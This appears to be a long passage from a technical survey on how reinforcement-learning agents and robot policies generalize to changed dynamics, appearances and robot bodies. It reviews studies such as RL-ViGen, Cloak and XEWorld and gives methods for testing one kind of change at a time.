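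A similar problem affects learned simulators. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy visits repeatedly. When they estimate the loss from data, they multiply the average one-step error by a coverage constant, which is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the data leave out states that the policy will reach, the guarantee no longer holds.

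### Choosing among several trained policies

An agent may have a library of policies learned under different conditions. Successor features let it reuse that library with little computation when the reward changes. For each policy, the agent learns how much of each reward-relevant feature, such as distance travelled, it can expect to accumulate. Multiplying those totals by the weights of a new reward and adding the results gives the policy's value under that reward. The totals depend on the dynamics, though, so the method normally requires every task to have the same dynamics.

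*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights that describes the dynamics, and bounds the agent's loss when the library's dynamics differ from the current ones. Part of this bound depends on the library task that best matches the new one, so one good match keeps that part small. Another part depends on the task whose dynamics match worst, because the agent follows whichever policy has the highest estimated value, and a bad match can produce an estimate that is much too high.

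The method overestimates the ledge crossing because it applies the new dynamics only to the first step and the library's dynamics to all later ones. On a floor with an 8% chance of slipping, it estimates the value of the dry-floor crossing as 0.92 × 0.99³ × 18 − 10 = 6.07, just above the detour's 6, but the true value is 2.90. Adding a library entry trained at exactly 8% would not help, since the agent would still follow the higher estimate. The bound is also too loose to use as a forecast, because its worst-match part is multiplied by nearly two million at γ = 0.99.

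The method did better in experiments than the bound would suggest. Nikulski and colleagues used a three-by-four grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They trained on four combinations of slip rate and step cost, then tested on 620. The agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method that trained on the same four combinations but had no description of the dynamics. In these tests the agent received the true slip rate and step cost. The theory also requires transition probabilities to be linear in known features, which Nikulski and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in robotic control.

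A version trained on varied dynamics but only one step cost made the largest errors in predicted value of the four agents compared. It still came second in choosing actions, at 91.3%. Value errors change a decision only when they change how the actions rank, which is one reason a large bound does not imply a bad policy.

### When similar environments are still hard

In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar show that whether training on a few slightly different environments is enough to find a policy for the whole family depends on the length of the task. For tasks of H steps whose total reward never exceeds 1, the simulation lemma limits the drop in reward to δH. If δ is far below 1/H, the problem is trivial, because a good policy for any one environment is good in all of them.

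Once δ is comparable to 1/H, the worst case becomes intractable. Malik and colleagues construct environments that differ by only this much and share a policy that is optimal from the start state in every one. A learner can solve each environment efficiently on its own. But even if it may try any action in any state, finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's can take on the order of |A|ᴴ or 2ᵈ trials, whichever is smaller. Here |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With four actions and forty steps, |A|ᴴ is about 10²⁴. The construction hides the shared policy among all possible action sequences, and solving the environments one at a time does not help find it. Training in advance so that the agent can adapt quickly later also takes this many trials in the worst case.

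They also prove that efficient learning is possible if one policy is nearly optimal from every state, including those it would not normally visit. The proof requires all the environments to share the same deterministic transitions, so it covers changes in reward but not in dynamics.

These are worst cases, and many real families are easier. On the four-step ledge, δ = 0.19 is close to 1/H = 0.25, yet the right policy is easy to work out by hand. The result still rules out a general guarantee that training on a set of similar simulators will be enough.

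### When to trust the estimate

The estimate is most useful when it is small. If the slip rate rises from 1% to 2%, the bound is 4 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.72, so the crossing is still worth at least 6.57. That is more than the detour is worth, so the robot can keep its policy without a trial crossing. If the slip rate rises to 3%, the bound is 1.44, and the crossing could be worth as little as 5.85. The calculation then no longer settles which route is better, but keeping the old policy loses at most 0.15 compared with the detour.

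An engineer can measure the slip rate one step at a time on a wet floor well away from the pit, but estimating a small rate takes many steps. At a true rate of 2%, two hundred steps give a standard error of one percentage point, as large as the change from 1% to 2%. Two thousand steps reduce it to about 0.3 points.

For continuous states, total variation is often the wrong measure. If a command used to lift the mug by exactly 10 millimetres and now lifts it by 8, the two outcomes never coincide and δ is 1, its maximum. Dann and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance instead, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move, here 2 millimetres. Multiplying this distance by the most that value can change per millimetre gives an upper limit on the one-step error. This works well in open space but badly beside a drop, where a few millimetres can separate a safe position from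 a fall.

Once δ times the number of steps approaches 1, the engineer needs to test the agent, unless they can work out the exact probabilities, as on the ledge. A test is also needed when the new dynamics may take the agent into states where nobody knows what its policy will do. A seven-joint arm needs one too, because the lemma compares the outcomes of the same command, and a seven-joint command has no match on the six-joint arm. For the robot at the pit, a net below the ledge would make a test safe enough to run. The test would also show what the robot does after a slip, which the engineer can't learn by measuring the slip rate.

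## What tests on new scenes and new robots have found

Researchers have run such tests on driving agents, walking robots, robot arms and robot hands, mostly in simulation. Agents that cope with new colours often fail on new roads or with new robot bodies. The cause of failure on a new robot is harder to establish, because the robot usually both looks and moves differently. Recent studies disagree about which difference stops a policy from transferring.

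### The benchmark behind the claim

RL-ViGen, the 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, is the source of the claim that changed actions and dynamics are harder to handle than changed appearances. Earlier benchmarks mostly covered a narrow set of tasks with new colours or backgrounds, and Yuan and colleagues worried that researchers were tuning their methods to those tests.

RL-ViGen has five groups of simulated tasks: driving, walking robots, indoor navigation, robot arms at a table, and a human-like robot hand. The test scenes can differ from the training scene in visual appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure (such as road layout) or robot body. Yuan and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds so that no comparison depended on one lucky run.

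They compared eight algorithms. DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL aim mainly to learn from little data. VRL3 is a strong method for the robot hand, and the other methods ran on top of it in the hand tasks. The remaining four aim at visual robustness:

- SVEA trains on heavily distorted images but calculates its learning targets from clean ones.
- SRM deletes random spatial frequencies from the training images, which removes some of their fine or coarse detail.
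- PIE-G uses an image encoder that has already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- SGQN learns which pixels matter for a decision and masks the rest.

The table gives average returns in scenes with new colours and lighting. The first three columns are for tabletop robot arms, and each adds a change to the one before. The last two are for four-legged walking robots. Returns are comparable only within a task group.

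| Method | Arm: new background | Arm: also moving light, recoloured arm | Arm: also video background | Walking: easy | Walking: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 305 | 175 | 142 | 260 | 224 |
| SRM | 275 | 156 | 64 | 326 | 201 |
| SGQN | 257 | 146 | 142 | 332 | 131 |
| SVEA | 242 | 144 | 75 | 343 | 202 |
| DrQ | 59 | 58 | 55 | 204 | 53 |
| CURL | 52 | 50 | 50 | 253 | 80 |
| DrQ-v2 | 48 | 52 | 45 | 236 | 89 |

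With a new background, the four robustness methods scored at least four times as high as the other three, but none was best in every test. SRM handled still backgrounds but not a video playing behind the arm. SGQN was near the top in the easy walking test but well behind the other robustness methods in the hard one, where the robot's colour was close to that of its surroundings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SGQN could no longer pick out the robot's outline.

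In the driving tests, which varied the weather and the light, SRM did best. DrQ also kept some of its performance, but Yuan and colleagues suspect this was because it took much the same actions whatever the camera showed.

The other three kinds of change caused more trouble:

- **Camera view.** Yuan and colleagues tested this on the robot hand. The hard setting at least doubled the largest shifts in the camera's position, angle and field of view. Nearly every method except SGQN then stopped working.
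- **Scene structure.** All the driving agents did badly once they left the highways they had trained on.
- **Robot body.** Agents trained with a Panda arm, then had to control a KUKA IIWA or a Kinova3. No method managed the switch, although the visual-robustness methods had a slight advantage.

### Other explanations for the same failures

The camera test weakens Yuan and colleagues' explanation that methods failed on new roads and new arms because the actions and dynamics had changed. Moving a camera changes only the observation function, yet almost every method failed in the hard setting. Widespread failure alone therefore does not show that changed dynamics or actions are the cause.

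Because the controller in the arm test kept the commands the same, the two main possible causes are how the arms responded to a command and how they looked. Two results in the benchmark suggest that looks mattered. The best return fell from 305 to 175 when the light moved and the original arm changed colour, even though its body stayed the same. The methods that did better on the new arms were also those designed to resist visual changes. Neither result is conclusive, because the moving light may have caused much of the drop and the advantage on the new arms was small.

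The road test is even harder to interpret. According to the paper's main text, the new roads came with heavy rain at sunset, but according to its appendix, the weather was the same as in training. If the weather did change, the result should be compared with driving in the same rain on the training road. One of the driving tests in the appearance category included that weather, but the published score averages it with a second kind of rain.

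The tests of different kinds of change also used different tasks. The published camera test used a robot hand, the layout test a car, and the body test an arm at a table. A camera shift might have done more or less damage to the driving agents. Yuan and colleagues gave numerical ranges for the camera and lighting changes, but not for the layouts and bodies, which they considered too complex to measure this way. Without a common scale, nobody can say whether a new arm is a harder kind of change than a new camera angle or just a bigger one. At the ledge, for instance, thick fog did more harm than a small rise in the slip rate.

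The robustness methods that did fairly well with new backgrounds did badly with a new arm, so a good score on new colours is weak evidence that an agent will cope with a new body. Visual tests alone are therefore not enough to support a claim of general robustness. These results don't show whether an engineer should work on the camera images or on the control of the new arm.

### Hiding the gripper from its own camera

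That choice matters to anyone with a large collection of robot data. Researchers have recorded many thousands of demonstrations with two-jaw grippers, but newer robots increasingly have hands with several fingers. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) tested whether a policy trained with one gripper can use another if it never sees either gripper.

The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. It learned without rewards, by imitating about 75,000 demonstrations by people operating a Franka arm with a two-jaw gripper. It receives images from one camera beside the robot and another on its wrist. The gripper fills a large area of the wrist image, in roughly the same place in every frame.

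Cloak handles appearance and movement separately. For appearance, software uses the robot's known geometry and current joint angles to calculate a mask of the pixels that the gripper covers in the wrist camera's image. The network then ignores every small patch of the image that is mostly gripper. During training, the software also adds random shapes to the mask and cuts holes in it, because otherwise the network could learn to rely on the outline of one gripper.

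The policy still outputs joint angles for the robot it trained on. Software calculates where those angles would put the two tips of the old gripper, then finds joint angles that put two tips of the new robot's gripper or hand in the same places. On a five-fingered hand, these are the tips of the thumb and middle finger. The reverse calculation converts the new robot's posture into the equivalent posture of the old one, which the policy takes as input.

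Piseno and colleagues ran the policy on physical robots. They mounted two of the new devices, a UMI gripper and a five-fingered Sharpa hand, on the same Franka arm, while the YAM robot had both a new arm and a new gripper. Each policy made 48 attempts per robot at placing objects in containers, taking them out, moving them next to other objects, and folding or unfolding towels. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the average percentage of each task's stages that the robot completed. The unmasked and masked policies converted movements in the same way.

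| Robot | No mask | Mask without random shapes | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gripper | 77.1 (89.3) | 70.8 (85.8) | 75.0 (88.0) |
| UMI gripper | 37.5 (69.0) | 62.5 (83.2) | 68.8 (85.1) |
| YAM arm and gripper | 43.8 (69.5) | 58.3 (77.8) | 70.8 (86.3) |
| Sharpa hand | 16.7 (54.4) | 39.6 (65.1) | 62.5 (81.8) |

Masking barely reduced success on the training gripper. On the three new robots, it recovered 76% to 81% of the success that the unmasked policy had lost. Standard errors are about five to seven percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Cloak and the unmasked policy on any of the three. The random shapes helped most on the Sharpa hand, whose outline is least like a gripper's.

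Success rates and progress scores can differ widely for the same attempts. With the UMI gripper, the unmasked policy got a firm hold of the towel in all 12 folding and unfolding attempts but completed none of them, yet its progress score was 67%.

Piseno and colleagues call the gripper's appearance "the binding constraint on zero-shot transfer". They argue that known geometry can be used to correct a mismatch in movement, but not what the network has learned to expect from the image. They also think some earlier successes avoided this problem, because one recent policy moved between arms but kept the same gripper, and another, LAP-VLA, moved between grippers that all had two jaws and the same colour. When they ran LAP-VLA on their own robots, it succeeded in 31.2% of attempts on the UMI gripper, 29.2% on the YAM robot and 31.2% on the Sharpa hand. This comparison is less controlled, because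 LAP-VLA was trained differently and Piseno and colleagues had to write part of the software that ran it.

The masking experiment isolates the effect of the mask well, but only for robots whose movements software has already converted. Nobody ran the policy without that conversion. On the Sharpa hand this would hardly have been possible, because the policy outputs only seven arm angles and one gripper signal, with no separate outputs for the five fingers. Movement was therefore also a barrier, but engineers already had a way around it.

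The tasks also suited this workaround, since all of them need only two fingertips in the right places and a firm grip. Piseno and colleagues acknowledge that they used the hand as a gripper, and that their method does not cover skills such as turning an object between the fingers. They also built a camera mount so that the fingers appeared in roughly the same part of the image as the old gripper. Differences between the hand and the gripper could have mattered more in a task that depended on the strength or reach of each finger.

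A policy trained without the wrist camera completed 36.5% of the stages on the training gripper and 37.8% on the Sharpa hand. The lack of a drop is consistent with the wrist image causing the transfer problem, but this policy did poorly on both, so its score had less room to fall.

### Predicting the movements of an unfamiliar robot

World models also seem to have trouble with a robot's appearance. In *XEWorld*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take a starting image and a sequence of actions and generate a video of what happens next. Engineers would like to use such models to test a policy or a plan without running the robot, which works only if the model can make accurate predictions for that robot.

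Chen and colleagues simulated five two-armed robots on 25 tasks. For each task and starting arrangement, they kept the objects, lighting and camera identical for all five, so any difference in the results had to come from the robot. This is much tighter control than in RL-ViGen's road test. However, the robots differed in both appearance and movement, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

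To separate the two, they measured how far each robot was from the other four in appearance and in reach. The appearance distance compares features that an image network extracts from pictures of the robots. The reach distance, which they call kinematic distance, compares the regions of space the robots can reach. They trained their main model on three robots and held out the other two, Franka and Piper. Franka and Piper are about equally far from the other robots in reach, but Franka is about twice as far as Piper in appearance.

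The researchers also varied how the model received its actions. One version received joint angles as numbers. Another received optical flow, an image that shows which way each visible part of the robot should move and how fast. Software calculated the flow from the commanded actions and the robot's known geometry. Image error in the table is LPIPS, which uses a trained image network to estimate how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical pictures.

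| | Franka | Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance distance | 0.107 | 0.052 |
| Reach distance | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Image error with joint angles | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| Image error with optical flow | 0.180 | 0.097 |
| Position error with joint angles, in pixels | 32.4 | 39.1 |
| Position error with optical flow, in pixels | 21.6 | 12.5 |

With optical flow, the model predicted Piper much better than Franka, as Piper's more familiar appearance would suggest. The image error on the three training robots was 0.056. The error in the predicted paths of objects was 16.1 pixels with Franka, 8.7 with Piper and 9.9 with the training robots.

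Chen and colleagues then trained five more models, each with a different robot held out. Image error correlated with appearance distance at 0.81 and with reach distance at 0.55. They conclude that current world models match two-dimensional visual patterns and have not learned how a robot moves.

The correlations are too weak to support that conclusion on their own. With five robots, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and neither does. The effects of the two distances are also hard to separate. In the published figures, the distances correlate at 0.89, largely because one robot, Aloha-Agilex, is the most unusual in both looks and reach. The outcome is also a measure of visual difference, which favours a visual explanation from the start. Finally, reach leaves out other aspects of a robot's body, including the number of joints, the strength of the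 motors and the way a gripper makes contact.

A second experiment varied the information the model received about the new robot's appearance. One still picture reduced the image error around the robot by 8% for Franka and 7% for Piper, and eight more views brought almost no further reduction. A picture of the robot in the correct posture for every frame reduced the error by 50% for Franka and 45% for Piper. Chen and colleagues infer that the model could not connect a still picture to a moving body. However, the frame-by-frame pictures also show where every part of the robot should be at each moment, so they help with movement as well as appearance.

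The joint-angle results also complicate the visual explanation. When the model received plain joint angles, Piper's familiar appearance helped little. Its image error was almost as large as Franka's, and its position error was larger. The same angles put different arms in different places, so what the model had learned about angles on one robot misled it on another. Familiar appearance made a large difference only after software had used the new robot's geometry to convert the angles into movements in the image. The same condition applies to Cloak's result, since a calculation had also dealt with the changed commands before the effect of appearance was measured.

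Chen and colleagues found that three other world models also performed worse on Franka, so the problem is not specific to their design. Further training on 25 recorded episodes of a new robot cut the image error by about 30%. But after further training on Franka, the model's error on the UR5, a robot it had already been trained on, rose by 69%.

All these scores measure prediction quality. A world model could draw a gripper in the wrong shape and still predict correctly that the mug will fall, or the reverse. No policy in *XEWorld* used these videos to choose its actions, so the study doesn't show how much a bad picture of the robot would harm control.

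### New hands without a camera

A policy that never receives an image cannot fail because of a change in appearance. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space*, Casas, Teal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies to turn a cube inside a simulated robot hand. Each episode had ten target orientations in sequence. The four hands were the four-fingered Allegro and LEAP, and the five-fingered Shadow and MANO (a model of a human hand).

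A single policy for different robot hands needs a shared command format. Casas and colleagues imagine a ball in the palm, scaled to the size of the hand, and let the policy command changes in the ball's shape. Five sections of the ball correspond to fingers. For each section, the policy chooses one sideways shift and two inward or outward movements, so a command is always 15 numbers. Software for each hand then finds joint angles that wrap its fingers around the new shape. The observations also use the ball's coordinates, so the policy gets the same kind of input from every hand.

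The next table shows the percentage of targets reached, then the average number reached in a row before the first drop (maximum ten). The last column is for policies trained on the two hands with a different number of fingers from the test hand.

| Test hand | Trained on this hand | Trained on the other three | Trained on the two with a different finger count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro (4 fingers) | 99.1 / 9.6 | 95.3 / 7.7 | 66.2 / 1.9 |
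| LEAP (4 fingers) | 99.7 / 9.8 | 95.5 / 7.7 | 80.8 / 3.7 |
| Shadow (5 fingers) | 99.3 / 9.6 | 85.7 / 4.4 | 83.2 / 4.0 |
| MANO (5 fingers) | 99.8 / 9.9 | 98.1 / 8.9 | 95.0 / 7.6 |

The results range from nearly complete transfer to very poor transfer, and a moderate loss on each attempt adds up over a longer task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of successes before the first failure, in up to ten attempts, is p + p² + … + p¹⁰. For p = 0.662 this gives 1.9, which matches the average run on the Allegro hand. The transferred policy's success rate there was a third lower than that of a policy trained on the hand itself, but its average run was 80% shorter.

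The number of fingers explains some of the loss. When the training set for the Allegro also included the other four-fingered hand, success rose from 66.2% to 95.3%. The same explanation works badly for the Shadow hand, where adding the other five-fingered hand to the training set raised success only from 83.2% to 85.7%. Something else about the Shadow hand must differ in a way that matters for turning a cube. (For walking robots, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, investigate the related hypothesis that training on more bodies improves transfer to new ones.)

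The command format suggests one possibility. It separates the joints that swing a finger sideways from those that curl it around the ball. The policy can command a sideways shift on any hand, but a finger without enough sideways movement can't carry it out, much as the robot at the pit still has "north" on its list of commands but can no longer go north. A policy that relied on such shifts would fail there even with a perfect view of the cube. The scores in the table can't separate this effect from those of finger length, fingertip shape or joint strength, because the hands differ in all of these.

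Further training can recover much of the lost performance. Casas and colleagues describe a policy that learned on the MANO hand alone and then trained on a second hand for 500 more rounds. Success rose from 85.7% to 95.8% on the Shadow hand, and by about one percentage point each on the Allegro and LEAP hands. How well training on one hand carries over to others without extra practice is less certain, because the starting scores in this comparison are identical to those of the policies trained on three hands. The paper describes different training for those policies, so the starting scores may not belong to the MANO-only policy.

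The hand study shows that a new robot body can make a policy fail without any change in appearance, even when the commands share a format. Because its policies use no camera, the study can't be used to compare this drop in performance with the drop from an unfamiliar camera image.

### Whether looks or movement matter more

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose the arm with the mug succeeds only if it locates the mug correctly and moves as intended. With a new body, vision and movement each work half the time, independently of each other, so the arm succeeds in 25% of attempts. Correcting movement first raises success to 50%, and then correcting vision raises it to 100%, so vision seems to account for 50 of the 75 lost percentage points. Correcting vision first would make movement seem to account for those 50 points instead.

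Piseno and colleagues corrected the movement first and then measured the effect of vision. Chen and colleagues did much the same when they turned joint angles into optical flow. Casas and colleagues removed vision and found performance losses caused by the body. All three results can be true of the same robot, so the binding constraint is whichever problem the engineers have not yet solved. For a gripper with known geometry and a simple task, that may well be the camera image.

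How well an agent transfers to a new hand also depends on the task. Picking up a block requires placing two fingertips correctly, and a geometric calculation can do this for many different hands. Turning a cube inside the hand depends on how each finger pushes and slides, which a calculation based on fingertip positions does not capture. Readers can therefore infer little about in-hand manipulation from Cloak's success rates, or about packing boxes from the losses on the Shadow hand.

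To measure the effect of physics on a camera-based policy, an experimenter would have to change the physics and leave the images alone. Neither RL-ViGen's published tests nor the experiments in *Cloak* and *XEWorld* do this. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark confirms that inverted or swapped commands alone can cause failure, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss they cause when a camera-based policy moves to a new robot. The heavy mug would make a suitable test because it looks the same as the light one. If the arm fails only with the heavy mug, the failure did not start with an unfamiliar image.

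## How to test for one kind of change at a time

Testing the arm with a heavy mug takes some preparation, because it is easy to change more than the weight by accident, or to blame the policy for failing at a task that no policy could do. The steps below are in the order an experimenter would take them.

### Name the part that changes

Wibowo and colleagues list five parts of the interaction that can change: the distribution of starting states, the observation function, the dynamics, the reward function and the policy's implementation. The implementation changes when a computer runs the same trained network differently, for example with its numbers rounded to fewer digits. The list omits the action space, so a test with a seven-joint arm or a missing command needs a sixth category. The experimenter should also state whether the change happens between training and testing, as in a zero-shot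 test, or while the agent is still learning.

Wibowo and colleagues compared three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a 30-by-30 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the setup and let learning continue for another 150. To change the dynamics, they made the obstacles move one cell per step. To change the observations, they shifted the agent's view of nearby cells by one cell in each direction. In other runs, they moved the starting area, altered the rewards, or rounded the numbers that the network uses to pick an action.

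They summarize each agent's response in a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end)].

Z_end is the success rate at the end of the period after the change. Z_final is the average success rate over that period, moved part of the way towards the average before the change. T_rec is the time the agent takes to get back to a target, here 90% success, and H is the length of the period. G is the rise from the lowest point to the end. Slow recovery lowers the score, especially if the agent still does badly at the end.

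| Changed part | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Observations | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Starting states | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Rewards | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

DQN did best of the three algorithms when the dynamics changed and worst when the observations changed, while PPO did the opposite. Someone who tested only one kind of change would therefore choose the worst of the three for the other. Each score is an average of five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

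The score also counts success before the change, so DQN's Z_final was 0.64 even though its success rate fell from 96% of episodes before its view shifted to 44% afterwards. The plain success rates belong next to the score. Because learning continued throughout, these results measure recovery, not zero-shot performance.

For robots that follow instructions and work from camera images, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort changes by their effect on the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if it alters the initial camera image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. With the instruction fixed, changes to the mug task sort as follows:

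| Change | Camera image | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted table | Different | Same |
| Heavier mug that looks the same | Same | Different |
| New arm or gripper | Different | Different |
| Mug in a new place | Different | Different |

The last row shows why this classification doesn't replace the list of components. Moving the mug means the arm must reach somewhere else, but every command still has the same effect as before. A slightly heavier mug does change the dynamics, but the change counts as behavioural only if an expert would lift the mug differently.

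Gao, Belkhale and colleagues tested vision-language-action models on a physical robot and checked whether a model that did well on one kind of change also did well on others. Across models, the average correlation was 0.84 between two visual tests, but 0.02 between tests from different categories. These figures are rough because only a few models were compared, but they are consistent with the RL-ViGen results.

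### Keep everything else the same

The heavy mug should have the same shape, colour and surface as the light one. The camera, starting positions, low-level controller, reward and time limit should also stay the same. In a simulator, the experimenter can reuse the random seeds so that each heavy-mug attempt starts identically to a light-mug attempt. *XEWorld* similarly gave five robots identical scenes.

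To confirm that nothing else changed, the experimenter should compare the simulator's settings and true states as well as the camera images. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. If someone lowers that to 30% and also mirrors the camera, the agent still appears to start on the left in 70% of episodes, although two things have changed.

Few benchmarks vary the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments in the 2023 version of their survey. Of these, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics, and most varied several at once. Ten environments varied only the observations. According to the survey's text, only the Real-World RL suite varied the dynamics alone, but the survey's table lists that suite as varying states and rewards too. Kirk and colleagues explain that new colours and layouts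 are easier to produce than a simulator with adjustable physics. They also point out that 21 of the environments generate content from a random seed, which makes it hard to vary one factor on purpose.

Newer benchmarks have improved the testing tools more than the published evidence. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, with separate modules that disturb the observations, the actions or the environment. An experimenter can switch on a single module, and only during testing, as a clean zero-shot test requires. But in their own tests of changed environments, Gu and colleagues kept the changes on during training as well. They also varied some factors together, such as gravity with wind strength, or an object's position with its colour. Those scores therefore don't measure how an agent copes with one unfamiliar physical change.

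Tests on physical robots have a similar gap. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues compared 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and robot policies, and only two covered hidden changes to an object, such as its mass or friction. Their own benchmark on the Bridge V2 dataset covers 13 of the 22 kinds of change they list, but not hidden changes in mass or friction, or a new robot.

### Choose how far to go beyond training

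Suppose an agent trains in two sets of episodes. In one, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 and gravity stays at 1. In the other, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 and friction stays at 1. Kirk and colleagues use this example to distinguish three kinds of test:

- **Interpolation** stays within the settings that training covered, such as friction 0.7 with gravity 1.
- **A new combination** pairs values that the agent has met separately but never together, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5.
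- **Extrapolation** takes at least one value outside its training range, such as friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5.

They also define a new combination geometrically, as a point that lies between training points. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 does not meet that definition, because its values add up to 1, while those of any mixture of the training settings add up to at least 1.5. It is the corner farthest from the training settings, so it is probably a harder test than friction 0.8 with gravity 0.8. A report should give the exact values as well as the label.

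The choice of test range can make a large difference to the score. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) trained agents to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. Within those ranges, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. With gravity as low as 0.98 or as high as 19.6, and string lengths from 0.03 to 0.6, scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37. A summary could describe either result as "performance under unseen gravity". For a simulated walking robot, with varied gravity and motor strength, scores outside the training ranges stayed between about 0.7 and 0.78.

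An extrapolation test should go beyond both ends of the training range, because a light robot may fail differently from a heavy one. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simulated walking robots. Each of its environments scales either body mass (with inertia) or ground friction, and keeps the reward and the rules for ending an episode the same. Training covers 0.66 to 1.52 times the normal value, and the tests use 0.44 to 0.53 times and 1.95 to 2.25 times, which leaves a gap on each side. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tests extrapolation only on the upper side, by doubling mass and damping.

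### Train a reference agent on the new system

A low score on the new system can mean that the policy failed to transfer or that the job has become harder for everyone. A reference agent, with the same network and amount of training but trained on the new system, helps to tell them apart. Write R(old, heavy) for the old policy's average return with heavy mugs, and R(ref, heavy) for the reference agent's. The generalization gap then splits into two parts:

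R(old, light) − R(old, heavy) = [R(old, light) − R(ref, heavy)] + [R(ref, heavy) − R(old, heavy)].

The first bracket estimates how much harder the new job is, and the second estimates how much the old policy loses because it wasn't trained on that job. The earlier policy shelved 95 of 100 light mugs and 60 of 100 heavy ones. If the reference agent shelves 93 of 100 heavy mugs, 33 of the 35 lost points are due to a failure to transfer. If it shelves only 65, the transfer loss is 5 points, and retraining would gain little. With 100 attempts each, the standard error of the difference between 60 and 65 is about 7 points, so the 5-point loss could easily be chance.

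The ball-and-cup scores need such a reference. At a tenth of normal gravity, a ball takes about three times as long to fall the same distance, so even an ideal agent might score less in the time available. Röder and colleagues compared only agents that had not trained at such extremes of gravity, so we can't tell how much of the drop in score was avoidable.

A reference agent gives only an estimate, because its own training can go badly. If the old policy beats it, the experimenter should train the reference longer, or from several random seeds, before drawing any conclusion.

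### State what the agent knows and what data it gets

Two agents can face the same physics with very different information about it. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) varies the mass, damping, friction and motor strength of simulated robots and compares several kinds of agent. One gets no information about the changes, another receives the true values, and another estimates them from its recent movements. A further method searches for the internal setting that earns the highest return on the target system. Because it uses returns from that system, its score is not a zero-shot result.

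An agent that receives the true values can score lower than one that has to infer them, so its score is not an upper limit. In the hardest ball-and-cup tests with numerical sensor readings, two agents that received the true gravity and string length scored 0.23 and 0.28, while an agent that inferred the conditions from its own experience scored 0.37. Röder and colleagues suggest that the informed agents had overfitted to the training values. When the walking robot worked from camera images, however, an informed agent came first, with 0.78 against 0.76. The informed agent therefore shows how much the information helps one particular network, and the experimenter still needs the reference agent.

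### Check whether the hidden parameter adds information

Randomizing a hidden parameter does not guarantee that an agent has to work out its value. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a way to check. Imagine two ideal models that predict the next state. One receives the current state and action, and the other also receives the hidden parameter, θ. Predictive headroom is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give to what actually happens. In the notation of information theory, it is

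I(θ; s′ | s, a),

the information that θ adds about the next state s′ once the state s and action a are known.

In Smirnov and colleagues' main example, an agent moves at random around a small walled grid while a hidden wind pushes it. The wind stays the same throughout an episode. They first measured how much the winds differ, averaging over all positions and actions and weighting every wind equally. The result was 0.871, which means a model that knows the wind gives the actual next state, on geometric average, about 2.4 times as much probability as a model that doesn't.

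The figure fell to 0.620 at the positions the agent visited, partly because walls block the wind. A model can also guess the wind from the agent's position, without any memory, because an agent at the east wall has probably been blown there. With position taken into account, the headroom was only 0.077, or about 8% more probability. A world model with a context encoder, a component that infers hidden conditions from recent experience, could therefore hardly improve one-step predictions here. If it did no better than a model without one, the result would be almost no evidence about context encoders.

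When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position every two steps without altering the wind, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.723. In another environment, where a hidden force pulls on a moving point, resetting only the point's position raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.143. Resetting its velocity as well raised the headroom to 0.473, because the velocity had also carried evidence of the force.

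Headroom can also be low because the parameter has little effect. When actions failed with a hidden probability of up to 0.9, the headroom was 0.055, but the figure for all positions was only 0.062, so resets would not help much. The experimenter would do better to choose another parameter, or states where it matters more. Widening the range of values does not reliably solve either problem.

Headroom measures information about the next state, not reward, so a change with low headroom can still do harm. If half of all days at the ledge are wet, knowing whether the floor is wet adds just 0.058 to the prediction of the first step. Yet a robot that always goes east loses 8.63 in reward on every wet day compared with taking the detour. A test with low headroom can therefore show whether a policy works under new dynamics, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can identify those dynamics.

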